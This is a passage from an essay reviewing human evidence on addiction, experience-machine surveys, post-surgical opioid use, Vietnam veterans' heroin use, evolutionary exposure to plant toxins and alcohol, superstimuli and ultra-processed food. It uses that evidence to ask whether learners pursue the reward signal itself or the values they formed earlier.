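People's reasons for abstaining give a little evidence about whether they want the drug. Emmanuel Centre's *Illicit Drug Use in Australia* gives results from the 2019 Australian survey, in which people who had never used illicit drugs could name more than one reason. About 73 percent said they weren't interested, 44 percent were worried about their health or about becoming addicted, and 32 percent mentioned the law. A planner who wanted the signal but feared the consequences would be interested but deterred. Most of these people sound more like Byrnes, who reports that the idea of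 taking cocaine doesn't appeal to him. However, "not interested" is also the easiest answer to give in a survey, so it shouldn't count for too much.

Fear of the police seems to deter cannabis use less than one might expect. In *Attitudes of Patients with Non-Psychotic Mental Disorders Towards Cannabis After Its Legalization*, psychiatric patients who had used cannabis in the past year worried about a police investigation almost as much as those who hadn't. The abstainers' most common reason was harm to their mental health, and nearly one in four feared becoming addicted. Fear of addiction is consistent with a planner protecting future reward, and also with Turner's argument that people foresee and reject a change in what they care about.

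Doctors are a better test, because they know what the drugs do and can get many of them. Hughes and colleagues (1992), in *Prevalence of Substance Use Among US Physicians*, found that doctors were less likely than other people their age to have used marijuana, cocaine or heroin in the past year. They were more likely to have used weaker opioids and benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium), mostly to treat themselves. So the best-informed people did not seek out the strongest drugs. But doctors also have more to lose than most people, and those who took opioids for pain or sleep were not seeking the reward signal when they reached it.

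### Would people accept a pleasure machine?

Someone may refuse a drug simply because of the harm it does. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a case where harm is a less likely reason to refuse. A machine could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. Once inside, you would think it was really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse, and he concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

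Most people refuse Nozick's hypothetical offer of life in an experience machine. When Dan Weijers put a version of it to students in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), 84 percent turned it down.

Felipe De Brigard suspected that many people refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency known as status quo bias. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the offer. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and that they could now stay or return to their real lives. Different students got different information about the real life:

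| The real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| No information | 46% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If contact with reality were what mattered most, the students should have wanted to leave. About half stayed, even with Monaco waiting for them.

We can combine the two surveys to estimate roughly how strong the bias is. In Weijers's survey, 16 percent would enter the machine, and in De Brigard's version with no information, 54 percent would leave it. If we assume that the two groups were alike, and that nobody would both enter the machine from reality and leave it for reality, then 16 percent choose the machine wherever they start, 54 percent choose reality wherever they start, and the remaining 30 percent keep whatever they have. On these figures, more people want reality than want the machine, but by a much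 smaller margin than in Nozick's original version. All three shares are rough because De Brigard's groups were small.

Weijers tried to remove the bias toward the familiar by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. People split almost evenly on where the stranger should spend the rest of his life. The scenario removes the bias, but it also removes the respondent's own family and plans, which may be much of what people refuse to give up when they are offered the machine themselves.

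Status quo bias may not be just an error here. If values formed earlier persist, people should be attached to the particular friends and projects they already have, and for someone who has lived in a machine since birth, those are all inside it. Staying in the machine would then express the same attachment as refusing to enter it. A learner that cared only about reward would have no such attachment to its present life.

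People's answers also depend on the form of the offer. In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 percent of people would connect to the machine, 53 percent would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences, and 89 percent would take a pill that improved how well they functioned. So some people probably refuse the machine because of the tank and electrodes. But that can't explain the gap between the two pills, which suggests that many people want their good experiences to come from dealing with the world.

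These surveys count against the prediction that nearly everyone would accept a strong and harmless supply of reward, though they are weaker evidence than a real offer would be. People may imagine the machine breaking down whatever the instructions say, and nobody in these studies had to live with the consequences of their answer. Nozick's machine also offers more than an electrode does, because it supplies the experience of friends and achievements along with the pleasure, so someone who would accept it might still refuse a bare pulse of current.

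### How many users become dependent

*Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) gives the best-known figures for what happens after people try a drug. Between 1990 and 1992, interviewers questioned 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54, and a computer program used their answers to determine whether they had ever been dependent. A person counted as dependent if they had at least three of nine signs, such as withdrawal symptoms or failed attempts to cut down, that lasted a month or recurred over a longer time.

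A later survey followed people over time. Drug Policy Facts quotes Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011), who estimated the chance of becoming dependent within ten years of first use and over a lifetime.

| Drug | Users who had ever been dependent, 1990–1992 | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some point in life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 31.9% | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Heroin | 23.1% | – | – |
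| Cocaine | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 15.4% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cannabis | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% |

The heroin figure is uncertain because only about 1.5 percent of the sample, or roughly 120 people, had used heroin. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 34 percent. Anthony and colleagues also point out that they could interview only users who had survived.

So a single dose doesn't lead to dependence in most people, even with cocaine or heroin. Among people in the later survey who did become dependent, half had done so within about four years of first use for cocaine, compared with 13 years for alcohol and 27 for nicotine. If nicotine caused dependence simply by revealing a reward that people had always wanted, it wouldn't take decades for half of the cases to appear.

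Some more recent figures are higher. Medical Xpress' *Younger age of first drug use associated with faster development* (2021) describes a study by researchers at NIDA, the US drug-abuse institute, in which about 30 percent of young adults had a heroin use disorder within a year of first using heroin. The figure for methamphetamine was 25 percent. "Use disorder" is a broader diagnosis than dependence and includes milder cases. But ISSUP notes that the data left out prisoners and homeless people outside shelters, so the true rates may be higher.

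Cougle and colleagues (2016) found that 49.9 percent of people who used cocaine every week were dependent, about three times the rate among everyone who had ever tried it. People who are becoming dependent use the drug more often, so this difference is weaker evidence than it first appears that repeated contact changes what people want.

Most people who have tried cocaine or heroin are not using it now. About 40.8 million Americans had tried cocaine by 2025, and SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* reports that 2.0 million, or one in twenty, had used it in the past month. For heroin, 412,000 of the 6.4 million who had tried it, or one in sixteen, had used it in the past month. Some former heroin users have switched to fentanyl and many have died, so the heroin ratio makes quitting look easier than it is.

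The first dose isn't always pleasant. In *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk*, 64 percent of 394 people addicted to opioids said that their first use had not been comfortable. After they had become dependent, 87 percent reported pleasure from the drug, and the other 13 percent said it had no effect on how they felt. Nearly all became dependent within a year of first use, although the time ranged from five days to 11 years. These are old memories, and the sample doesn't include people who disliked the drug and never took it again. Still, something other than the pleasure of the first dose must have brought most of these people back, perhaps friends who used the drug or a second try that went better.

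### Who chooses to try

We can't infer from these percentages what would happen if a randomly chosen person took the drug, because users select themselves. *Transitions in Illicit Drug Use Status Over 3 Years* reviews a study of adults which found that people were more likely to start using illicit drugs if they had suffered childhood abuse, had relatives with drug or alcohol problems, or had a mood, personality or alcohol disorder. Unmarried people were also more likely to start, and among people who had started on cannabis or cocaine, those who were unmarried were more likely to become dependent.

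If the same troubles lead people both to try a drug and to become dependent on it, the rate of dependence among users overstates the risk for everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people in a population of 1,000 are vulnerable. Half of them try a drug, and 30 percent of those who try it become dependent. Only a tenth of the other 800 try it, and 5 percent of those become dependent. That makes 180 users, of whom 30 + 4 = 34, or 19 percent, become dependent. If all 1,000 people had tried the drug, 60 + 40 = 100, or 10 percent, would have become dependent.

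The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Some people abstain because they have watched a parent drink and think they would do the same, and they may be right. Warner, Kessler and Hughes (1995) found that different characteristics predicted who used drugs, which users became dependent, and whether their dependence lasted. So dividing people into vulnerable and safe is too crude.

Many people first use drugs when they are too young to have thought much about it. According to NIDA's *Reported use of most drugs remains low among U.S. teens*, 66 percent of American 12th graders in 2025 had abstained from marijuana, alcohol and nicotine, so about a third had used at least one. If values formed earlier protect people only when they can foresee what a drug will do, early users should be the least protected. NIDA researchers found that adolescents developed substance use disorders faster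 than young adults after first trying cannabis or misusing prescription drugs. But adolescents who start early also tend to have harder lives, and their brains are still developing, so foresight may explain little of the difference.

### Opioids after surgery

A surgical patient who takes an opioid wants pain relief and often doesn't know beforehand how the drug will feel. Such cases therefore come much closer to an experiment on the effect of contact with the drug by itself.

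*New Persistent Opioid Use After Minor and Major Surgical Procedures in US Adults* (Brummett et al., 2017) used insurance records for 36,177 patients who had not been taking opioids in the year before their operation. Patients counted as new persistent users if they filled another opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days after surgery. The rate was 5.9 percent after minor operations and 6.5 percent after major ones, compared with 0.4 percent among similar people who had no surgery.

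Major operations hurt more and for longer, so if lasting surgical pain explained most of the persistent use, the first two rates should have been further apart. Smokers, people with earlier alcohol or drug problems, and people who already had back pain or arthritis were more likely to continue. But one extra prescription several months later doesn't establish addiction. In *Incidence of and Risk Factors for Chronic Opioid Use Among Opioid-Naive Patients in the Postoperative Period*, Sun and colleagues (2016) counted use as chronic only if a patient had at least ten prescriptions or more than 120 days' supply in the first year, excluding the first three months. The rates ranged from 0.12 percent after a caesarean to 1.4 percent after a knee replacement, compared with 0.14 percent without surgery.

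People who have surgery differ from people who don't, whichever definition one uses. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) found a way round this in *Opioid-Prescribing Patterns of Emergency Physicians and Risk of Long-Term Use*. Patients in an emergency department don't choose their doctor, and doctors in the same hospital differ widely in how readily they prescribe opioids. The researchers compared older patients who happened to see a generous prescriber with those who happened to see a sparing one:

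| | Sparing prescribers | Generous prescribers |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who left with an opioid prescription | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Patients on opioids long-term in the following year | 1.16% | 1.51% |

For every hundred patients, 16.8 extra prescriptions went with 0.35 extra long-term users, or about one for every 48 prescriptions. Since chance largely decided which doctor a patient saw, this is good evidence that contact with the drug can cause continued use in people who never sought it, but that it seldom does. The one in 48 is not a rate of addiction, because some long-term users may have had pain that the first prescription showed could be treated, and because doctors had to keep renewing the prescriptions.

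More exposure to opioids raises the risk of misuse. Brat and colleagues (2018), in *Postsurgical Prescriptions for Opioid Naive Patients and Association With Overdose and Misuse*, followed about a million surgical patients, of whom 0.6 percent were later diagnosed with opioid misuse. Each refill was associated with a 44 percent higher rate of misuse. Patients who were already developing a problem would have asked for more refills, so the drug doesn't account for all of that increase.

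### Dopamine drugs in Parkinson's disease

The share of Parkinson's patients who develop the compulsive urges described earlier depends on which dopamine drug they take, and estimates of that share also depend on how long doctors follow the patients.

In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), Weintraub and colleagues examined 3,090 patients. Compulsive buying affected 5.7 percent, gambling 5.0 percent, binge eating 4.3 percent and compulsive sexual behaviour 3.5 percent. Among patients taking dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, 17.1 percent had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9 percent of the other patients, most of whom took L-dopa.

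The disease itself doesn't seem to cause these symptoms. Weintraub, Papay and Siderowf (2013) screened 168 newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken any dopamine drug, and 143 healthy people. About a fifth of each group reported at least one symptom, on a questionnaire that picks up much milder problems than the 2010 study counted.

A single examination misses people whose problems start later or have already ended. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal Analysis of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, followed 411 patients and estimated that about 52 percent of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop an impulse control problem within five years, against 12 percent of those who never had. Age is unlikely to account for this fourfold difference, although doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who may be more prone to such problems anyway.

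Far fewer patients come to crave the medicine itself. Pezzella and colleagues (2005) found compulsive overuse of dopamine drugs in 3 to 4 percent of 202 patients. The difference would make sense if patients learn to crave whatever they were doing when the reward seemed to arrive. A slot machine pays out immediately after a press, whereas a tablet takes most of an hour to work.

These patients are the clearest human example of contact with a drug changing what someone wants, because they took it to treat Parkinson's disease and developed urges, such as gambling, that they had not sought. But in the patients Corvol and colleagues followed, the urges gradually went away after the patients stopped taking the agonist. At least some of the change therefore depended on continued use of the drug, unlike the lasting sensitization that Robinson and Berridge describe.

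### Heroin in Vietnam

By 1971, cheap and very pure heroin was available almost everywhere American soldiers served in Vietnam. Most users smoked it. The government feared a wave of addicts coming home and asked Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St. Louis, to find out what happened to the soldiers after they returned. Her team interviewed about 900 enlisted men who had returned in September 1971, and took urine samples to check what they said about their current drug use.

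Hall and Weier (2017) summarize the main results in *Lee Robins' Studies of Heroin Use Among US Vietnam Veterans*:

| | Share of returning men |
|---|---|
| Used heroin in Vietnam | 34% |
| Became addicted there | 20% |
| Used heroin in their first year home | 10% |
| Became addicted again in that year | 1% |

More than half of the men who used heroin in Vietnam became addicted, a much higher rate than in any of the civilian surveys. But only about one in twenty of the addicted men became addicted again in their first year at home.

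Robins, Helzer and colleagues (1980) report in *Vietnam Veterans Three Years After Vietnam* that half of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam used heroin again after they came home, but only an eighth became addicted again within three years. Even among veterans who used it more than once a week for a considerable time, only about half became addicted again.

These results are hard to explain if each dose permanently raises the value of the drug. Redish's simplest learner would have kept that raised value after returning home. Incentive sensitization fits the results better, because a drug's pull depends on cues, and the men had left those cues behind in Vietnam. The results also fit the view that earlier values persist, since the men went back to families, jobs and plans that they had cared about before they encountered heroin.

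More ordinary factors may explain much of why the men stopped. Heroin in the United States was expensive and weak, and people usually injected it. The army also tested soldiers' urine before they left and kept back anyone who failed, which gave addicted men a strong reason to stop and helped them through withdrawal. We can't tell from the study how many would have stopped if they could still have bought pure heroin for a few dollars at home.

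### Is addiction a disorder of choice?

The psychologist Gene Heyman thinks the veterans were typical. In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), he argues that most addicts in the general population recover, usually by about age thirty and usually without treatment, and that they do so for the kinds of reasons that affect other decisions, such as money, children, the law and the respect of people they know. Heyman says that if addiction responds to such things, as Alzheimer's disease does not, it is better understood as choice gone wrong.

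Surveys support him on how many recover. In a companion paper on remission, also from 2011, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated how long dependence lasts:

| Drug | Eventually recover | Time for half to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 99.2% | 5 years |
| Cannabis | 97.2% | 6 years |
| Alcohol | 90.6% | 14 years |
| Nicotine | 83.7% | 26 years |

People keep using legal drugs the longest. That is hard to explain if only the strength of the reward signal determines how long they continue, but easy if they respond to cost and disapproval.

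Heyman also proposes a way that sensible choices can add up to an addiction. In an example with invented numbers, a day with the drug is always worth 2 more than a day without it, but every day becomes less enjoyable the more the person has been using. If d is the share of recent days spent on the drug, a day without it is worth 8 − 6d and a day with it is worth 10 − 6d. Someone who decides one day at a time always takes the drug and ends up at d = 1, where each day is worth 4. Someone who compares whole months sees that never using makes each day worth 8. Neither person has a damaged reward system, and the first can start deciding the way the second does, which is what Heyman thinks happens when people quit.

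Clinicians find this hard to recognize in their patients. *Characteristics and comorbidities of patients on opioid agonist therapy in Switzerland* describes people who take methadone or a similar medicine. They had typically first used heroin in 1993, more than twenty years before the study began. In 2014–2016, 41 percent were still using heroin, and in 2022–2024 a quarter were. Nearly all had also used cocaine, and 73 percent had injected drugs. In Robins's study also, the few veterans who went into treatment after coming home relapsed about as often as civilian patients.

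Both pictures can be accurate. Among 1,000 people like those Anthony and colleagues interviewed, about 838 never try cocaine. Of the 162 who do, 27 become dependent. If half of those 27 recover within about five years, as the remission figures suggest, 13 or 14 are still dependent at that point, and nearly all of them eventually stop.

Suppose, for simplicity, that 14 of the 27 recover after 3 years and the other 13 after 15. The quick group spends 14 × 3 = 42 person-years dependent, and the slow group 13 × 15 = 195. On any given day, 195 of every 237 dependent people, or 82 percent, belong to the slow group, although it makes up less than half of everyone who was ever dependent. If slow recoverers are also more likely to seek help, a doctor at a clinic will see hardly anyone else, so she would be wrong to infer from her patients, who rarely just stop, that addicts in general rarely do.

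The surveys have the opposite fault, because they miss many of the worst cases. *A 33-Year Follow-up of Narcotics Addicts* (Hser et al., 2001) traced 581 men whom California had committed to compulsory treatment for heroin addiction in the early 1960s. By the late 1990s, 284 of them were dead. A household survey at that point would have missed the dead and could have counted many of the survivors as recoveries.

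High recovery rates also don't settle how much choice a person has while addicted. People recover from depression without treatment, and nobody infers that they chose to be depressed. Heyman's better evidence is that people are more likely to recover when they have stronger incentives to. Doctors with drug or alcohol problems, for instance, can lose their licences if they fail a test. *Five Year Outcomes in a Cohort Study of Physicians Treated for Substance Use Disorders* (McLellan et al., 2008) followed 647 doctors who completed treatment and went back to work under supervision, and reports that monitoring detected misuse in only 126 of them (19 percent) over five years. The 647 exclude the doctors who failed the programme, about a fifth of the total, and a doctor has more to return to than most people addicted to heroin.

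## Whether drugs and superstimuli were new to the species

Evolution may have prepared people for heroin even if they have never taken it. If their ancestors regularly ate similar chemicals, people could have inherited a taste for such chemicals or an aversion to them, and either would affect what they do when they first encounter the drug. For example, if someone refuses heroin because of an inherited dislike of poisons, that is little evidence that values learned earlier in life hold when people can reach their reward signal.

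### The standard account

Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge set out the standard view in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (1997). They argue that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them are new in evolutionary terms. Such drugs bypass the systems that normally process information about the world and act directly on old brain mechanisms that control emotion and behaviour. A drug that produces good feelings therefore falsely signals that something has helped the user survive or reproduce. This signal takes over both "liking" and "wanting".

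Roy Wise, quoted in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’* (Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan, 2013), wrote that addiction is recent because it largely depends on the control of fire for smoking, the hypodermic syringe, and the cork and bottle. People have selected drugs for their effect on the dopamine system, but that system did not evolve to respond to drugs.

### Poisons that plants make

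Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008), in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, object that the most popular drugs are plant poisons or close chemical copies of them. Nicotine, cocaine and morphine evolved because they stopped animals eating the plants. When researchers altered tobacco plants to make less nicotine, the plants lost three times as much leaf to herbivores. The paradox of drug reward, as Sullivan and colleagues call it, is that chemicals that evolved to deter animals also reward them.

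Liver enzymes provide evidence that humans have long been exposed to plant poisons. A family of enzymes called cytochrome P450 breaks down most drugs and plant poisons, a role that grew when plants and animals spread onto land about 400 million years ago. If humans had stopped encountering plant poisons, mutations should gradually have ruined the genes for these enzymes. Without selection, the ratio of genetic variation that changes an enzyme to variation that leaves it unchanged should be about 1. In 11 of these genes, sequenced in 93 people, the ratio was 0.27, and for the main enzyme that breaks down nicotine it was 0.08. Selection has evidently been removing most of the mutations that change these enzymes.

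The body also treats nicotine as a poison. Hagen and colleagues report that it activates bitter taste receptors and that 0.6 milligrams, about one light cigarette's worth, can make a non-smoker sweat and feel sick. Hagen and Tushingham complain in *The Prehistory of Psychoactive Drug Use* that the idea that drugs hijack the reward system is widely accepted but "has never been empirically tested".

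This evidence makes it hard to maintain that humans evolved in a world without drugs, but it doesn't show that their reward systems were exposed to strong doses. P450 enzymes break down many chemicals, so they could have evolved in response to poisons that had no effect on the reward signal. Hagen and colleagues describe human exposure to nicotine as new, so the body's defences against it must have evolved against something else.

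The liver also protects the brain best against swallowed drugs, because blood from the gut passes through it first. Smoked or injected drugs skip this step. Sullivan and colleagues reply that people in prehistoric societies chewed or smoked plants, and sometimes treated them chemically so that the drug was absorbed in the mouth. They think people could have done this for more than 100,000 years because the methods are simple, but that isn't evidence that anyone used them so early.

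They accept that heroin may be a true mismatch, far more pleasurable than anything in ancestral environments, but reply that hardly anyone uses it. In a 2004 survey, 0.2 percent of Americans used heroin, while 34 percent used tobacco. That is a fair reason not to base a general theory of drug use on heroin. But much of the evidence on what people and animals give up for a drug comes from heroin and cocaine, so the concession matters more here than in their argument.

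### An appetite for small doses

Hagen and colleagues propose that people evolved to take plant poisons in careful amounts, perhaps because the poisons harm parasites more than they harm the person. Farmers still use nicotine and arecoline, which comes from betel nuts, to rid animals of worms. Among hunter-gatherers, people who use tobacco or cannabis tend to have fewer worm infections, though this correlation could have other causes.

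Hagen and colleagues' best argument concerns dose. People eat sugar by the tens of grams, but they take nicotine by the milligram, in amounts not far below a lethal dose. Yet smokers rarely overdose, and when the nicotine content of their cigarettes changes, they smoke differently and keep the level in their blood roughly steady. Hagen and colleagues find it surprising that a mechanism for eating large amounts of food would control nicotine intake this precisely by accident.

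The two rats described earlier that could adjust their own brain current also kept it within narrow bounds, even though their ancestors had never encountered electrical brain stimulation. Steady dosing therefore doesn't require an appetite that evolved for the substance, and may occur simply because too much is unpleasant.

Hagen and colleagues argue that if drugs reward anyone with a working reward system, children should take them as readily as they eat sweets. But blood tests of 5,932 American children aged 3 to 10 found no clear sign that any of them used tobacco, although 1,111 lived with a smoker. Parents and laws keep cigarettes away from children, but children also drink very little coffee, which is much easier for them to get.

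This is a problem for the claim that drugs attract any learner that can reach them. It is much less of a problem if a learner has to feel a drug's effect before being attracted to it, because a child who spits out coffee never gets enough caffeine to learn from it. Bitterness could delay that first experience without protecting the learner afterwards.

### Alcohol before brewing

Alcohol is the exception among popular drugs, since yeast makes it from sugar in ripe fruit and it contains calories. It also has the best record of ancestral exposure. In *Hominids adapted to metabolize ethanol long before human-directed fermentation*, Carrigan, Uryasev and colleagues inferred the genetic sequences of nine extinct versions of ADH4, an enzyme in the mouth and stomach, then made and tested them. The older versions barely worked on ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. About 10 million years ago, in a common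 ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, a single change to the enzyme made it about 40 times more efficient at breaking down ethanol.

The improvement was largest at low concentrations. An enzyme of this kind runs at a fraction of its top speed given by

S / (K + S)

where S is the concentration of alcohol and K is the concentration at which the enzyme reaches half speed. The mutation reduced K from about 3,570 millimoles per litre to 43. In fruit pulp with 0.32 percent alcohol, or about 70 millimoles per litre, the older enzyme would run at 2 percent of its top speed and the newer one at 62 percent.

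The figure of 0.32 percent comes from *Ethanol ingestion via frugivory in wild chimpanzees* (Maro, Sandel and colleagues, 2025), which measured alcohol in about 500 ripe fruits from 20 species that chimpanzees eat in Uganda and Côte d'Ivoire. Weighted by how long chimpanzees spend eating each species, the average was 0.32 percent in Uganda and 0.31 percent in Côte d'Ivoire. A chimpanzee that eats 4.5 kilograms of fruit a day would take in about 14 grams of alcohol. Adjusted for body weight, that is equivalent to a person having more than two drinks a day.

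Urine tests support the estimate. Smithsonian magazine's *Wild Chimpanzees Love to Eat Boozy Fruit* describes a February 2026 study in which 17 of 20 samples from Ugandan chimpanzees contained a breakdown product of alcohol above the test's threshold.

But animals that eat alcohol are not necessarily seeking it. Campbell, Maro and colleagues (2022), in *Dietary ethanol ingestion by free-ranging spider monkeys (Ateles geoffroyi)*, found no significant relation between a fruit's alcohol content and how much of the fruit the monkeys ate before dropping it. In *Alcohol discrimination and preferences in two species of nectar-feeding primate*, captive aye-ayes, a kind of lemur, did prefer nectar with more alcohol, up to 4 or 5 percent. The paper notes that the aye-ayes' ancestors acquired the same ADH4 mutation independently. *Tools to tipple* reports that wild chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea use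 leaves to soak up fermented palm sap, and that some show signs of drunkenness. But they can get this sap only where people have tapped the palms.

The mutation may also have had no use when it first appeared, as Carrigan and colleagues acknowledge. They think it spread because our ancestors had begun to eat fermenting fruit from the forest floor. Maro and colleagues' results do not support that explanation. They found almost the same alcohol content in fruits that chimpanzees usually eat on the ground as in those they eat in the trees (0.27 and 0.26 percent). But they tested ripe fruit, and fruit that has lain on the ground for days could contain much more alcohol.

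It isn't clear that chimpanzees feel the alcohol they eat. Spread over a twelve-hour day, 14 grams comes to about 1.2 grams an hour, and a human liver can clear roughly 7 grams an hour. Nobody has measured how fast chimpanzees clear alcohol, and a large meal of figs could deliver 10 grams at once. Still, our ancestors quite possibly ate alcohol every day for millions of years and were hardly ever drunk. If so, they were familiar with alcohol but not with a strong effect from it on the reward signal.

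### When drinking makes people ill

The body breaks down alcohol in two steps, first into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and then into harmless acetic acid. A gene variant common in East Asia, ALDH2\*2, disables the enzyme for the second step. Acetaldehyde then builds up and makes the drinker flush, feel sick and have a racing heart. Chen, Kraemer and Mochly-Rosen (2022), in *ALDH2 variance in disease and populations*, estimate that 540 million people carry ALDH2\*2. A variant of the ADH1B gene also raises acetaldehyde, by speeding up the first step.

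*Effect of ALDH2 rs671 and ADH1B rs1229984 polymorphisms on habitual alcohol use* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 146,374 Taiwanese adults by genotype. Of those with two disabled copies of ALDH2, 0.2 percent drank habitually, compared with 11.0 percent of those with two working copies and the slow form of ADH1B. People don't choose their genes, so this is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of drinkers with abstainers. The variants made no difference to smoking, which suggests that they act through the unpleasantness of alcohol rather than a general attraction to drugs.

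These variants both spread quickly, but researchers disagree about when and why. Chen and colleagues put the rise of ALDH2\*2 in the last 2,000 to 3,000 years, while *Exploring the genetic diversity of the Japanese population* cites an estimate of about 8,000 years. Peng, Shi and colleagues (2010), in *The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations*, link the ADH1B variant to the spread of rice farming, and others suggest protection against parasites, hepatitis or tuberculosis. According to *Recent Selection on a Class I ADH Locus Distinguishes Southwest Asian Populations*, resistance to alcoholism is unlikely to be the cause in itself.

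The variants add a punishment soon after the drink, and don't seem to protect people by making alcohol less rewarding. Disulfiram blocks the same enzyme, so alcoholics who take it get the protection that others inherit. But a strong enough incentive can still outweigh the punishment. In Japan and Taiwan, the share of heavy drinkers with one disabled copy of ALDH2 rose from 2 or 3 percent to between 17 and 26 percent within a few decades. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to social pressure and growing tolerance of the flushing.

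### Tinbergen's gulls and the beetles on the bottles

A *superstimulus* is an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one. The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen made the idea famous in the mid-twentieth century. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. Tinbergen and his student Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked at a thin red rod with three white bands about a quarter more often than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also found that an oystercatcher would try to sit on an artificial egg far bigger than its own.

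These responses make sense if selection acts only on how animals respond to things they meet. A chick that pecks more at whatever is redder and thinner does well as long as the reddest, thinnest thing in the nest is its parent's bill. Nothing in its ancestors' lives would have selected against pecking at a striped rod even more than at a bill.

This kind of mistake can be fatal. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with brown beer bottles. The bottles were shiny and brown like a female but much larger, and small bumps near the base reflected light as her wing cases do. Gwynne and Rentz put out four bottles, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. The males stayed on the bottles until someone removed them. Ants were biting one male as he tried to mate, and a dead male covered in ants lay nearby.

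The beetle pursued cues that had indicated a female during its species' evolution. Nothing in the case suggests that it was seeking a reward signal, or even that it had learned from one. The newly hatched gulls hadn't had time to learn much either.

Learning within a lifetime can produce the same kind of error. In a 1959 experiment, H. M. Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a light of one colour for food and gave them nothing for pecking at a slightly yellower one. They then pecked most at a greener light that had never brought them food. So evolution, reward or both can lead an animal to prefer an exaggerated stimulus, even if it doesn't care about the reward signal itself.

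### What refined food does

Refined food is the superstimulus most people encounter. *Sugar Addiction* compares it to drugs because people learned to process both into stronger forms. But refined food still acts through the tongue and gut. Sweetness and fat once reliably indicated calories, and in most refined food they still do, so the eater gets the calories as well as the signal.

In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health tested how ultra-processed food (industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals) affects appetite. Twenty adults lived in a clinic for four weeks and ate as much as they liked, spending two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on unprocessed food. The meals offered in both diets contained the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. People ate about 500 kilocalories more a day on the ultra-processed diet, and they gained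 0.9 kilograms on it and lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet.

But the participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant. If they had been overeating for more pleasure, they should have rated the ultra-processed food higher. They ate it faster, and it had more calories per mouthful, so they may have eaten more before they felt full.

A 2025 brain-scanning study from the same institution supports the same conclusion. Valerie Darcey, Hall and colleagues gave 50 young adults an ultra-processed milkshake and found no significant average rise in dopamine in the striatum. Such scans can miss small changes, but they detect the effect of many addictive drugs, so the milkshake's effect was probably much smaller than that of those drugs.

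Ultra-processed food doesn't always make people gain weight. In a British trial published in 2025, Samuel Dicken and colleagues gave 55 adults an ultra-processed diet and a minimally processed diet for eight weeks each. Both diets followed official advice on healthy eating. People lost about 1 percent of their body weight on the ultra-processed diet and about 2 percent on the minimally processed one.

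The World Health Organization counted 890 million adults with obesity in 2022, about one in six. Obesity is a poor measure of how many people feel compelled to eat, because weight also depends on genes, income, illness and exercise. About 14 percent of adults meet the criteria on questionnaires that apply the signs of drug addiction to food, which is close to the share of drinkers in the 1990s American survey who had ever been dependent on alcohol. The similarity may mean little, because the questionnaires measure something different from a clinical diagnosis.

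Someone who eats too much cake may be failing by the standard of evolutionary fitness, but they are doing what they learned from reward. They want cake, and they get the reward by eating it. Preferring a pill that set off the reward signal without the cake would be closer to wireheading, and overeating is no evidence that they would prefer the pill.

### Paying to want less

Many people would like to be less drawn to food, and GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide now make that possible. These drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. In a Gallup survey published in October 2025, 12.4 percent of American adults reported taking these injections to lose weight, up from 5.8 percent in early 2024. Users often say they no longer think about food all the time.

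Like alcoholics who take disulfiram, people who take semaglutide for obesity are changing what will attract them later, even after a lifetime of eating refined food. Prolonged contact with a reward therefore doesn't always make people want to keep wanting it. The attraction itself seems to persist, since people in the main trial of semaglutide for obesity regained two-thirds of their lost weight within a year of stopping the drug.

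Many users of GLP-1 drugs had known for years that they ate more than they meant to, but recognizing the pull was not enough to overcome it, and demand took off only when an effective drug became available. That demand is not clear evidence against the idea that people plan for reward, since better health and more admiration bring rewards of their own. The use of these drugs is better evidence that people can act against a particular attraction than that they care about something other than reward.

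### Which encounters were really new

An encounter is a clean case of first access if the learner's ancestors never met anything like it and it reaches the reward signal without passing through senses that evolution had already tuned.

| Encounter | Earlier exposure of the species | What the stimulus passes through | How clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current or light in the brain | None | No sense organ | Clean |
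| Injected or smoked heroin and cocaine | Related plant poisons, in weaker and slower forms | The blood, with little or no taste and no first pass through the liver | Partial |
| Tobacco and betel nut | Many similar plant poisons | Bitter taste, nausea | Partial, less so |
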